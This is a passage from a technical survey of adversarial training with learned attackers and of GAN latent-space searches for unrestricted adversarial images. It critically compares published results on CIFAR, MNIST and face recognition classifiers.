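The first term is small when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and the second penalises large perturbations. If $c$ is too low, the perturbations become huge, and if it is too high, the generator produces no perturbation. The method sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size, so the size can vary between images. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage over FGSM, which changes every image by the same amount even though some are much easier to attack.

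Training alternates between updating the generator on one batch and updating the classifier on another, with the classifier's losses on unaltered and attacked images weighted equally. The generator's learning rate is a thousandth of the classifier's. At that rate, a generator that received only the image would probably fall far behind, but this one takes the classifier's gradient as input, which immediately reflects every change in the classifier.

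Lee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a deliberately small classifier. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images, averaged over 50 runs. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5% | 44.3% |
| Dropout | 78.5% | 46.3% |
| FGSM | 78.1% | 45.2% |
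| Generator | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Generator and dropout | 81.6% | 50.7% |

Training with the generator improved ordinary accuracy more than dropout did. Training on strong attacks usually lowers it, as with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, so the generator's perturbations may have been fairly mild.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The trained classifier resisted attacks better than one trained with FGSM, but every attack in the comparison took a single gradient step. Classifiers trained on one-step attacks can resist such attacks and still fail completely under PGD. Training also took three to four times as long as FGSM training.

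### Three attackers compared

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, used PGD in their tests and varied what the generator receives. They trained three attackers, each jointly with its own classifier:

- The image-only attacker outputs $\delta = g(x)$, as Wang and Yu's generator does.
- The gradient attacker also receives the loss gradient at the image, so $\delta = g(x, \nabla_x L(x))$.
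- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker's network twice and computes a new gradient in between.

The two-step attacker's first output is $\delta_0 = g(x, \nabla_x L(x))$, which gives the altered image $x_0 = x + \delta_0$. Its final perturbation is

$$\delta = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_0 + g\big(x_0, \nabla_x L(x_0)\big)\Big)$$

This has the same form as two steps of PGD, with a trained network in place of the sign function. A tanh layer limits each output of $g$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the sum within the budget.

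The classifier was a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained for 100 epochs. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). For each of the three attackers, the accuracy is the lowest of five runs.

| Training | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 1,311 |
| Image-only attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | 294 |
| Gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 618 |
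| Two-step attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 805 |

Training with the image-only attacker produced almost the same classifier as ordinary training, with high accuracy on unaltered images and no robustness. Giving the attacker the classifier's gradient as well raised robust accuracy by 51 points. The gradient depends on the classifier's current weights and, through the loss, on the correct label, so it gives the attacker information about both. Jiang and colleagues did not test how much each kind of information contributes.

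An image-only generator can do better than this. Wang and Yu trained a Wide ResNet against one and reached 49.6% accuracy under PGD, though possibly at half the budget. They also updated the generator five times for each classifier update, while Jiang and colleagues updated each network once per batch and found the image-only attacker unstable to train.

Even so, the successful attackers resemble a learned optimiser more than a GAN. An optimiser is a rule that turns the current gradient into the next step. PGD uses a fixed rule, while these attackers learn theirs. Like a GAN's generator, they are trained in alternation with an opposing network, but they do not imitate a dataset or start from a latent code, and no discriminator evaluates their output. Jiang and colleagues call their approach "learning to learn", a term for training one network to optimise another.

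The learned rule was nearly as strong an attack as PGD with 100 steps on the classifiers that trained with it. The classifier trained with the two-step attacker had 52.71% accuracy under that attacker and 52.12% under PGD. The classifier trained with the gradient attacker had 49.68% under its own attacker and 47.72% under PGD.

But the result depended on the attacker's architecture. Jiang and colleagues tried a faster attacker that reduces the image's resolution partway through the network. A classifier trained with the gradient version of this attacker had 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the classifier's scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The two-step version gave lower accuracies, 46.12% and 40.82%. Classifiers trained with the larger attackers in the main experiment were more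 accurate under Carlini–Wagner than under PGD.

### The choice of baseline

Jiang and colleagues took the PGD baseline's CIFAR-10 accuracies from Mądry and colleagues, whose 20-step attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%. Because Jiang and colleagues did not train this baseline themselves, part of the difference between the methods could come from other training settings.

For CIFAR-100, they trained the baseline themselves with ten-step PGD for the same 100 epochs, so the comparison is fairer.

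| Training on CIFAR-100 | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 1,355 |
| Gradient attacker | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 623 |
| Two-step attacker | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 825 |

The two-step attacker still had an advantage of more than seven points, with a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) used the published settings but could not reproduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy that Jiang and colleagues reported. They had no access to the original code. With their own settings, a classifier trained by Jiang and colleagues' method reached 48.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while one trained with PGD reached 50.03%.

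Dong and colleagues also trained a better PGD baseline on the same type of 34-layer Wide ResNet, using early stopping (ending training before the classifier overfits) and a better-chosen weight decay (a penalty on large weights). This classifier scored 54.52% under 20-step PGD and 86.41% on unaltered images, slightly above the two-step attacker's classifier on both measures. The seven-point gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from comparison with an outdated baseline.

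The attackers reduced training time, but using fewer PGD steps would also do that. If the PGD timing on CIFAR-10 used ten steps, as on CIFAR-100, each step added about 120 seconds to an epoch. The gradient attacker added 511 seconds to an ordinary epoch of 107 seconds, about as much as four PGD steps. The two-step attacker added 699 seconds, about as much as six. Jiang and colleagues did not compare their attackers with four-step or six-step PGD training.

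They also combined the gradient attacker with adversarial interpolation training, which moves an image's internal features relative to another image's and softens its label. This raised accuracy under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack from 61.69% to 73.46%. Both figures were higher under a 20-step version of the attack, at 64.79% and 74.88%, so a stronger attack might lower them further.

### An optimiser with 120 weights

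In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first tested whether strengthening the attack used during training makes a classifier more robust. On MNIST, they searched for each PGD step size instead of fixing it. Training with this stronger attack raised robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% under the stronger attack. The search required too much computation for routine use, so they trained a small recurrent network to choose the steps.

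This network handles each colour value of each pixel separately. It keeps a hidden state $h_t$ of ten numbers, which summarises the gradients at that position so far. At step $t$, it receives the current gradient $g_t$ and computes

$$\delta_t = \tanh(V h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t)$$

The change $\delta_t$ is added to the pixel value, and a projection keeps the result within the budget. $V$ and $U$ have ten weights each and $W$ has 100, for a total of 120. Xiong and Hsieh left out the constant terms that such networks normally include, because a constant would keep pushing the image away from a maximum where the gradient is zero.

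The network uses the same 120 weights at every position and never receives the image. It therefore cannot memorise a perturbation for each training image or recognise objects, and can only learn how to use the sequence of gradients. Its success is good evidence that a learned attacker can work purely as an optimiser.

Ten steps of the learned rule reduced the accuracy of a PGD-trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to 41.07%. Ten PGD steps reduced it to 42.32% and 100 PGD steps to 40.75%, so the learned rule achieved most of the further reduction that PGD gained from 90 more steps.

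Training with it gave a modest gain. The next table shows the lowest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several attacks. It includes TRADES, a training loss that penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on an original image and its attacked version. Every method used ten inner steps.

| Training | VGG-16 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40.8% | 45.1% |
| Learned optimiser | 42.9% | 46.0% |
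| TRADES with PGD | 45.9% | 52.7% |
| TRADES with learned optimiser | 47.2% | 54.1% |

Changing the loss to TRADES helped more than changing the optimiser did. The learned optimiser increased robustness slightly but roughly doubled training time, because it still computes ten gradients and then has to update its own weights. Jiang and colleagues aimed to increase robustness and reduce computation.

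### A learned starting point for a single step

A generator can also choose where a gradient attack begins. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, replaced the random start of FGSM training with the output of a three-layer network:

1. Compute the sign of the loss gradient at the original image.
2. Give the image and these signs to the generator, which outputs a starting perturbation within the budget.
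3. Compute the gradient again at this starting point and take one FGSM step from there.

The classifier trains on the result, and the generator trains to raise the loss after the FGSM step. The attack therefore needs two gradients per image.

Jia and colleagues removed each input in turn to find out which one matters. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The table compares each classifier's best checkpoint with its final one.

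| Generator's input | Best version | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Gradient signs only | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Both | 48.5% | 47.9% |

With the image alone, the classifier suddenly lost its robustness late in training, as can also happen in FGSM training with a random start. This did not happen with the gradient alone, but the result was no better than two-step PGD, at 44.5%. The improvement over PGD came from using the image and gradient together. The image clearly helped here, where there were only two gradients, but an optimiser that sees ten successive gradients may not need it.

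The next table compares the complete method with gradient attacks on the same network, using the best version of each classifier.

| Training | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 73.8% | 37.1% | 51 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.3% | 44.5% | 77 |
| Four-step PGD | 86.2% | 45.1% | 119 |
| Ten-step PGD | 82.3% | 48.7% | 265 |
| FGSM, learned start | 84.9% | 48.5% | 83 |

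On a Wide ResNet, the learned start nearly matched ten-step PGD in less than a third of the time, scoring 51.2% after 533 minutes against 51.7% after 1,914 minutes. This is stronger evidence for using a generator than the timings of Jiang and colleagues, because the comparison includes short PGD attacks.

The short PGD attacks may have been unnecessarily weak. Their step sizes were a half and a quarter of the budget, and Jia and colleagues describe the attack as starting from the original image. From there, a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step, so larger steps might have narrowed the gap.

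The learned start's advantage over a random start also depended on the training schedule. With a shorter schedule that raises and lowers the learning rate, FGSM with a random start no longer collapsed and scored 42.9% after 15 minutes. The learned start scored 46.2% after 23 minutes, and ten-step PGD scored 46.8% after 71 minutes.

Jia and colleagues got the best results when they updated the generator only once for every 20 classifier updates. More frequent updates slowed training and made the classifier less robust. Rare updates probably suffice because the classifier's current gradient gives the generator most of the information it needs, so it doesn't have to relearn its attack whenever the classifier changes.

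### A distribution of perturbations for each image

The generators described so far output one perturbation for a given image and gradient. Dong and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on only one attack may remain vulnerable to others within the same budget. Adversarial Distributional Training therefore looks for a whole distribution $p$ of harmful perturbations around each image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] + \lambda H(p)\Big]$$

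The entropy $H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[\log p(\delta)]$, weighted by $\lambda$, is higher when the distribution is more spread out. Without this term, the attacker would do best by always choosing the perturbation with the highest loss, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, and the method would be ordinary adversarial training.

If the distribution could take any form, the best one would give each perturbation a probability proportional to $e^{L/\lambda}$. Suppose three perturbations have losses of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50, and $\lambda = 0.05$. Their probabilities are then about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.00003. The entropy term makes the attacker vary its choice between the two similarly harmful perturbations, but the attacker still almost never picks the weak one.

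A real generator cannot represent every distribution. In the main version, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each colour value. A random number $r$ from a standard normal distribution then gives the change

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(\mu + \sigma r)$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, for instance, $r = 1$ gives a change of 0.60 times the budget and $r = -1$ gives 0.29 times. Since the randomness comes only from $r$, the gradient of the loss can pass through this formula to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then to the generator's weights. The generator receives the image and two loss gradients, one at the original image and one at its FGSM version. Dong and colleagues added the gradients because Jiang and colleagues had found that the image alone worked poorly.

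They tested two alternatives. One fits $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each image, without a generator, using seven gradient steps with five random samples at each step. The other uses a generator that takes a vector of 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly. This allows more complicated distributions, but their entropy has no simple formula. An additional network is therefore trained to recover the random vector from the perturbation, which is possible only if different vectors lead to different perturbations.

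The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer Wide ResNet. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all six attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| Separate distribution for each image | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| Generator with mean and spread | 87.8% | 50.0% |
| Generator with random vector | 88.0% | 49.8% |

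The generators improved on PGD training by about one and a half points while nearly halving the training time. Fitting each distribution separately took almost five times as long as PGD training and gained only half a point over the mean-and-spread generator, so the amortisation gap had little effect here. The more flexible generator did not make the classifier more robust.

The mean-and-spread generator also improved robust accuracy from 24.5% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 73.4% to 75.0% on SVHN with a budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, however, it beat the better PGD baseline, which used early stopping, by only 0.4 points under 100-step PGD (54.6% to 54.2%).

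Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied perturbations. Random samples from the separately fitted distributions were 1.95 apart on average, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. Raising $\lambda$ increased entropy and robustness, but a very large value reduced robustness. They also reproduced Jiang and colleagues' method with the same classifier and generator architectures, but with the generator producing a single perturbation. The resulting classifier was 48.55% accurate under 20-step PGD, 3.4 points below the one trained with the mean-and-spread generator.

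The entropy term does more than add variety, though. Apart from constants and a part that depends only on $r$, its contribution for each colour value is

$$\log\sigma + \log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)$$

The first part rewards a wider spread. The second falls without limit as the perturbation approaches the edge of the budget, so it favours smaller perturbations. These could therefore explain some of the gain here, just as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* credited them for the benefit of random starts. The experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of variety.

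Dong and colleagues also trained new generators to attack classifiers that were already trained. Against the PGD-trained classifier, the mean-and-spread generator was nearly as strong as 20-step PGD, leaving 50.5% accuracy compared with 50.0%. It was weaker than PGD against an undefended classifier, leaving 9.2% accuracy compared with 0%. A robust classifier's loss changes more smoothly around each image, which may make its weaknesses easier for a shared generator to learn.

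### Variety from random noise

Jang and colleagues had already tried to generate perturbations that were both strong and varied in 2019, with a method called L2L-DA. As Baytaş and Deb (2021) describe it in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, the generator receives random noise along with the image and gradient. It strengthens the perturbation over several rounds, and an extra loss term rewards diversity. According to Baytaş and Deb, L2L-DA improved on the robustness that Jiang and colleagues had reported.

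Xiong and Hsieh got less favourable results when they ran Jang and colleagues' public code with its recommended settings. On CIFAR-10, the trained classifier's lowest accuracy under several attacks was 34.3% with VGG-16 and 44.2% with a Wide ResNet, compared with 40.8% and 45.1% for PGD training. The generator has 500,944 weights, and an epoch took 1,972 seconds, compared with 269 seconds for Xiong and Hsieh's 120-weight optimiser. The recommended settings may not have suited VGG-16, and Xiong and Hsieh were promoting a competing method, but these results provide no evidence that the added variety helped.

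Baytaş and Deb went further and removed both the image and the gradient from the generator's input. Their generator turns a random vector into a perturbation, which they add to a training image. This avoids computing a loss gradient for each image, but the perturbation cannot depend on the image it is added to.

The earlier example with data points at +1 and −1 shows the drawback. A generator that randomly shifts both points up or both down has a mean loss of 0.338, the same as a constant shift, while attacking each point separately gives 0.474. Randomizing the shift does not help because the generator still lacks information about each input.

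Baytaş and Deb use a different objective, which may partly compensate for this. They measure the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal features for a set of original images and those for the perturbed images. This distance is the smallest average cost of moving one set of points onto the other. For example, if two images have the feature values 0 and 2, and their perturbed versions have 1 and 3, each point moves by 1, so the distance is 1 when cost equals distance moved.

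The generator increases this distance without using labels. The classifier minimises it along with the usual cross-entropy, so it learns to produce similar features for original and perturbed images. Baytaş and Deb report robustness comparable to that of several gradient-based and generative methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with better accuracy on unaltered images.

Some of that robustness may come from the feature penalty rather than the generator. Defences based on features also need to be tested against attacks that target those features. Dong and colleagues tested feature scattering, an earlier defence whose perturbations also maximise the difference between original and attacked features. Feature scattering kept 68.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD but only 37.5% under an attack that makes an image's features resemble those of an image from another class.

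## Searching a GAN's latent space for adversarial images

The attacks used in adversarial training start from a real image and can change it only slightly. A GAN that generates whole images allows larger changes. An attacker can keep the generator fixed and search for a latent code that produces an image the classifier mislabels, such as a 7 with an unusual slant.

In this literature, "latent" usually refers to the code that a GAN's generator turns into an image. Some papers instead use it for the hidden features of the classifier under attack, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute from an image. A search over codes can only find images the GAN can generate. Attacks that use the classifier's features do not search a space of images, and they more closely resemble AdvGAN.

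### A search with three goals

Song and colleagues used a GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a code $z$ and a class $y$. Alongside the generator, they trained an auxiliary classifier $c$ to predict the class of real and generated images. They trained the generator partly to produce images that $c$ would classify as $y$.

The attack starts from a random code $z^0$ and adjusts it step by step. To make the target classifier $f$ mistake an image of class $y_s$ for class $y_t$, it minimises

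$$-\log f\big(y_t \,|\, g(z,y_s)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\ 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y_s \,|\, g(z,y_s)\big)$$

The first term falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. The second keeps the code's $m$ entries near their starting values by penalising the average excess of their movements over $\epsilon$, which is a distance in the code, not in pixels. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the entries of a two-entry code move by 0.2 and 0.4, the excesses are 0.1 and 0.3, and their average is 0.2. Without this term, the search might reach the same image from every start. The third term steers the search towards images that the auxiliary classifier still recognises as the requested class.

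Song and colleagues explain the attack's success with the same linear argument that explains FGSM, but they apply it to the entries of the latent code instead of to pixels.

In a second version of the attack, the search also adds a little noise to the finished image:

$$g(z,y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau)$$

The search adjusts both the latent code and $\tau$, which has one entry per pixel value. This allows images that the generator cannot produce by itself, but only within $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ of an image that it can produce.

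### Results against defended classifiers

Some defences come with a proof. For one MNIST classifier, by Wong and Kolter, the proof guarantees that perturbations within a budget of 0.1 can succeed on at most 5.8% of test images. Generated images also fooled this classifier, and raters confirmed the requested digit in 88.8% of those that did. As Song and colleagues point out, this does not break the guarantee, because the proof does not cover newly drawn digits that are far from every test image.

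A simpler way to get around the proof is to give PGD a larger budget. Song and colleagues raised the budget until PGD succeeded about as often as their search, which required 0.2 for this classifier and 0.31 for another classifier with a proof. Raters then saw each adversarial image beside a real one and tried to pick out the artificial one. They correctly identified 87.6% and 92.9% of the PGD images, respectively, compared with 78.2% and 76.8% of the images from the latent search. The search therefore produced more natural-looking images at a similar success rate, although raters still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

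The next table covers adversarially trained classifiers. For the latent search, an image counts as a success only if the raters' majority vote matched the requested class. The CelebA classifier labels photographs of celebrities as male or female.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Small-perturbation attack | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
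| SVHN, ResNet | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The table shows that training on small perturbations gave little protection against larger changes. It does not show that the search is a better optimiser than PGD, because the search had much more freedom to change the image. The search also had to produce a particular mistake, while the small perturbations could cause any mistake.

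The raters saw only images that had already fooled the classifier, so the success rates do not show how many starting codes the search had to try.

Most of the images exploited weaknesses of one particular network. Song and colleagues tested five other classifiers on the MNIST images that had fooled the adversarially trained network and that the raters had approved. The five classifiers labelled 77.1–95.1% of these images correctly. With added noise, the range fell to 63.0–84.9%, so the noise helped the images transfer even though it had not affected success against the original MNIST target.

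### Starting from a real image

A random starting code gives a new image, but a tester may want to know how a classifier behaves around a particular photograph. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a second network for this purpose. Their inverter $I$ takes an image and estimates the code from which the generator $G$ would draw it. The attack then looks for the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer:

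$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The search needs only the classifier's predictions. It draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$. If none of them changes the prediction, it widens the range by 0.01 and draws again. Once some codes change the prediction, it keeps the one closest to $I(x)$. A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it was about four times as fast.

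The method needs no gradients, so it also works on classifiers that have none, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to sentences, whose words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. One classifier correctly classified "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a sentence about a man grilling. After the search changed the first sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier classified it as following from the sentence about grilling.

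The condition $f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$ requires the classifier's answer to change, but the new answer may be correct. In one test, where the classifier had to tell churches from towers, some attacks sharpened a roof, narrowed a building or turned a tree into a tower. If an altered photograph now shows a tower, the classifier has made no mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small change in the code preserves the class, and that large changes sometimes altered it.

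This problem gets worse as the classifier improves. A perfect classifier would change its answer only when the correct label changed, so every "adversarial example" the search found would be a false alarm. The MNIST results fit this pattern. The search had to move an average distance of 1.24 in the latent space to fool a random forest with 90.45% accuracy, but 1.61 to fool LeNet, an early convolutional network with 98.71% accuracy. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people said 88% of the images made to fool the forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet.

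Zhao and colleagues propose using the latent distance to measure robustness without labels. Among 80 neural networks, the more accurate ones generally required larger changes. But these networks differed in size, regularisation and amount of training data, and the comparison used ordinary test accuracy. Because a classifier can be accurate without being robust, the comparison does not establish that the distance measures resistance to deliberate attacks.

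### Retraining the generator so that its samples attack

A latent search requires a new optimisation for each image. The alternative is to change the generator's weights so that a random code gives an adversarial image.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, did this in two stages. They first trained an ordinary class-conditional GAN. They then made a copy of its generator and trained the copy to fool the target classifier, while a second loss term kept its output close to the original's:

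$$\alpha\, H\big(f(G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)),\, y_t\big) + \beta\,\big\|G_{\text{original}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z,y)\big\|_2$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier predicts the wrong class $y_t$, and $\rho$ is small random noise. The original generator stays fixed and provides a reference image for each code.

The table gives attack success rates against four MNIST classifiers trained on iterative attacks, following Mądry and colleagues.

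| Attack | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.9% | 36.2% | 9.6% | 81.1% |
| Latent search of Song and colleagues | 84.6% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 44.5% |
| AT-GAN | 91.4% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 99.7% |

AT-GAN generated 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for the latent search. AT-GAN's time, like AdvGAN's, excludes training the generator.

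Wang and colleagues also argue that the attack generator's output has almost the same distribution as real data, but this cannot be literally true of a successful attack. The four classifiers misclassified between 0.9% and 1.5% of ordinary test images, so a generator that matched the data exactly would fool them about that often, not 90% of the time. Their proof applies to the limit in which the attack generator's images become identical to the original generator's, and in that limit there is no attack. The images may still look realistic, but the proof does not show that they do.

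In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) kept the discriminator during the second stage instead of tying the generator to its earlier output. The generator can then produce images very different from its original ones, as long as the discriminator accepts them. They intended this freedom to help the attack adapt to classifiers trained on its images.

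The two aims pull against each other. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator on both from the start, the gradients of the realism loss and the attack loss ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions, so a step that improved the attack made the images less realistic. Starting with an already trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also combined the losses so that neither keeps improving the total once it is good enough:

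$$s(l_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(l_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1+e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2+l & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the attack accepts any wrong class, the attack loss is the classifier's score for the requested class minus its highest score for another class. If the classifier is right by 3 points, $s$ is 5. If it is wrong by 3, $s$ is 1.05, and if it is wrong by 6, $s$ is 1.002, so the generator can lower $s$ by almost nothing by making a mistake more confident. In most MNIST experiments, about one training step in ten used this combined loss, and the rest used the ordinary GAN loss.

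Dunn and colleagues attacked the same certified classifier by Wong and Kolter. People confirmed the requested digit in 80% of the images that fooled it, compared with the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported. In side-by-side comparisons with real digits, people took the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, against 21.8% for the latent search.

The images were also far from the training data. For ten that looked similar to real digits, the nearest training image differed by 0.838 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's guarantee covered changes of at most 0.1 per pixel.

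The paper reports that the retrained generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search. This figure compares numbers of network passes, not measured times. The search takes 100 to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks, while the retrained generator needs one forward pass. The comparison leaves out the retraining.

The method also worked with BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet. After 40 training steps, a ResNet-152 misclassified more than 99% of BigGAN's images. Making the network choose a particular class was harder and took about 100 steps to succeed on more than 10% of images. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. The human checks covered only MNIST, so some of the ImageNet images counted as misclassified may no longer show the requested object.

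### Whether an auxiliary classifier keeps the image realistic

Wang and colleagues object that the auxiliary classifier in the latent search cannot ensure a realistic image, because a network can confidently recognise a digit in a picture that is meaningless to people. The human ratings support this objection. Although the search optimised every MNIST image so that the auxiliary classifier would recognise the intended digit, the raters rejected more than a tenth of the images. Song and colleagues hoped that the auxiliary and target classifiers would make largely unrelated mistakes, but they relied on the human votes.

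AT-GAN's replacement has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the original generator drew the right class and that the copy stayed close enough to preserve it. Dunn and colleagues criticise AT-GAN for treating every requested label as correct instead of measuring how many are. They add that its distance penalty restricts the attack without guaranteeing that the images stay within any fixed budget.

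The control experiment used images that fooled the certified classifier but came from a GAN that had never been trained to attack it. People saw the requested digit in only 66% of these images. Retraining the GAN to attack the classifier raised this to 80%, which still left the label of one image in five in doubt.

### Attacking with a limited number of queries

An online service may return only its top answer and charge for each one. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, built an attack for this case with StyleGAN2, a generator that produces detailed faces. The attacker starts with a photograph of one person and wants a similar picture that the system recognises as someone else.

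1. An encoder network estimates codes for the source photograph and for a photograph of the target person.
2. The search starts at the target's code, whose image the system already recognises as the target.
3. It moves the code towards the source's code. Queries near the point where the answer changes let it estimate which direction is safe.
4. It accepts only codes whose images still receive the target's name, and stops when the query allowance runs out.

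Every attack therefore "succeeds" from the beginning, so the reported 100% success rate is uninformative. The useful measure is how closely the final image resembles the source. Na and colleagues compared their method with HopSkipJump, which performs the same kind of search directly on pixels. The classifier distinguished 307 celebrities. A higher similarity score or a lower perceptual difference indicates a closer resemblance.

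| Queries | Similarity, pixel search | Similarity, latent search | Perceptual difference, pixel search | Perceptual difference, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search did better with few queries. Its early images are plausible faces, while the pixel search begins with a visible mixture of noise and features from two photographs. By 20,000 queries, the pixel search was ahead on both measures. It can keep adjusting individual pixels to get closer to the source photograph, but the latent search is limited to faces that StyleGAN2 can generate.

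The comparison also favours the latent search by scoring its final image against the generator's reconstruction of the source photograph instead of the photograph itself, which leaves out any error the encoder introduced. Na and colleagues also selected test photographs for which the classifier gave the same answer on the reconstruction as on the original.

They then attacked a commercial celebrity recognition service, with the provider's permission. An attack would take about 20,000 queries and, at a tenth of a cent each, cost roughly $20. The average similarity over five attempts was 0.694, well below the result on their own classifier. Some images were unconvincing even when their codes were close to the source's, so distance between codes does not fully predict what a person sees.

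The GAN's training data limits what an attacker can find. In one experiment, Na and colleagues generated random faces and counted how many of the 307 identities the classifier assigned to at least one of them. With 1,000 faces, a generator trained on the same celebrity collection as the classifier covered 242 identities, and one trained on a different collection of faces covered 183. After 80,000 faces, the classifier had recognized 274 identities with more than 90% confidence in the first generator's images, and 200 in the second's. These faces are not necessarily adversarial, since they may resemble the people the classifier named. Neither generator would help find a failure caused by a camera fault missing from its training images.

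### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have changed both the search method and the generative model. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) still uses a class-conditional GAN, but replaces gradients with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of codes and keeps the best. It scores each code by generating an image from it and running the attacked classifiers on that image. It searches for misclassified images and for ambiguous ones, for which the classifier's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. Ambiguous images could show where a classifier is uncertain, although an image can also be ambiguous because the GAN has generated something between two classes.

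*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) still uses gradients but replaces the GAN with the encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, a different kind of image generator. The encoder turns the original photograph into a code, the attack adjusts that code, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Because the encoder was trained together with the decoder, the method does not need a separate inverter like that of Zhao and colleagues.

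All these searches look for one failure at a time. In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) aim to map whole regions of failures. Their query-based method learns to predict how badly the classifier will do on untried inputs, then queries it both along the predicted edge of a failure region and inside the region. They report that, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the method found more representative sets of failures than several query-based attacks did. Such a set would be more useful than a single striking image to someone auditing a classifier, but the method needs the classifier's output probabilities, which not every service provides.

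Detectors have also begun to cover larger changes. In *AEGIS*, Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) trained a GAN-style discriminator to classify images as unaltered or as one of five types of attack, including rotations and texture changes. The five types do not include images found by searching a latent space.

### Giving the generator the classifier's features

*AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) uses "latent" in the other sense, for the features that the target classifier computes from an image. Its generator receives the features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and a vector of random noise, where AdvGAN's generator receives the image itself. It then produces the whole adversarial image instead of a perturbation. The generator's loss is lower when the image looks realistic, the classifier gives the correct class a low probability, and the image is close to the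 original.

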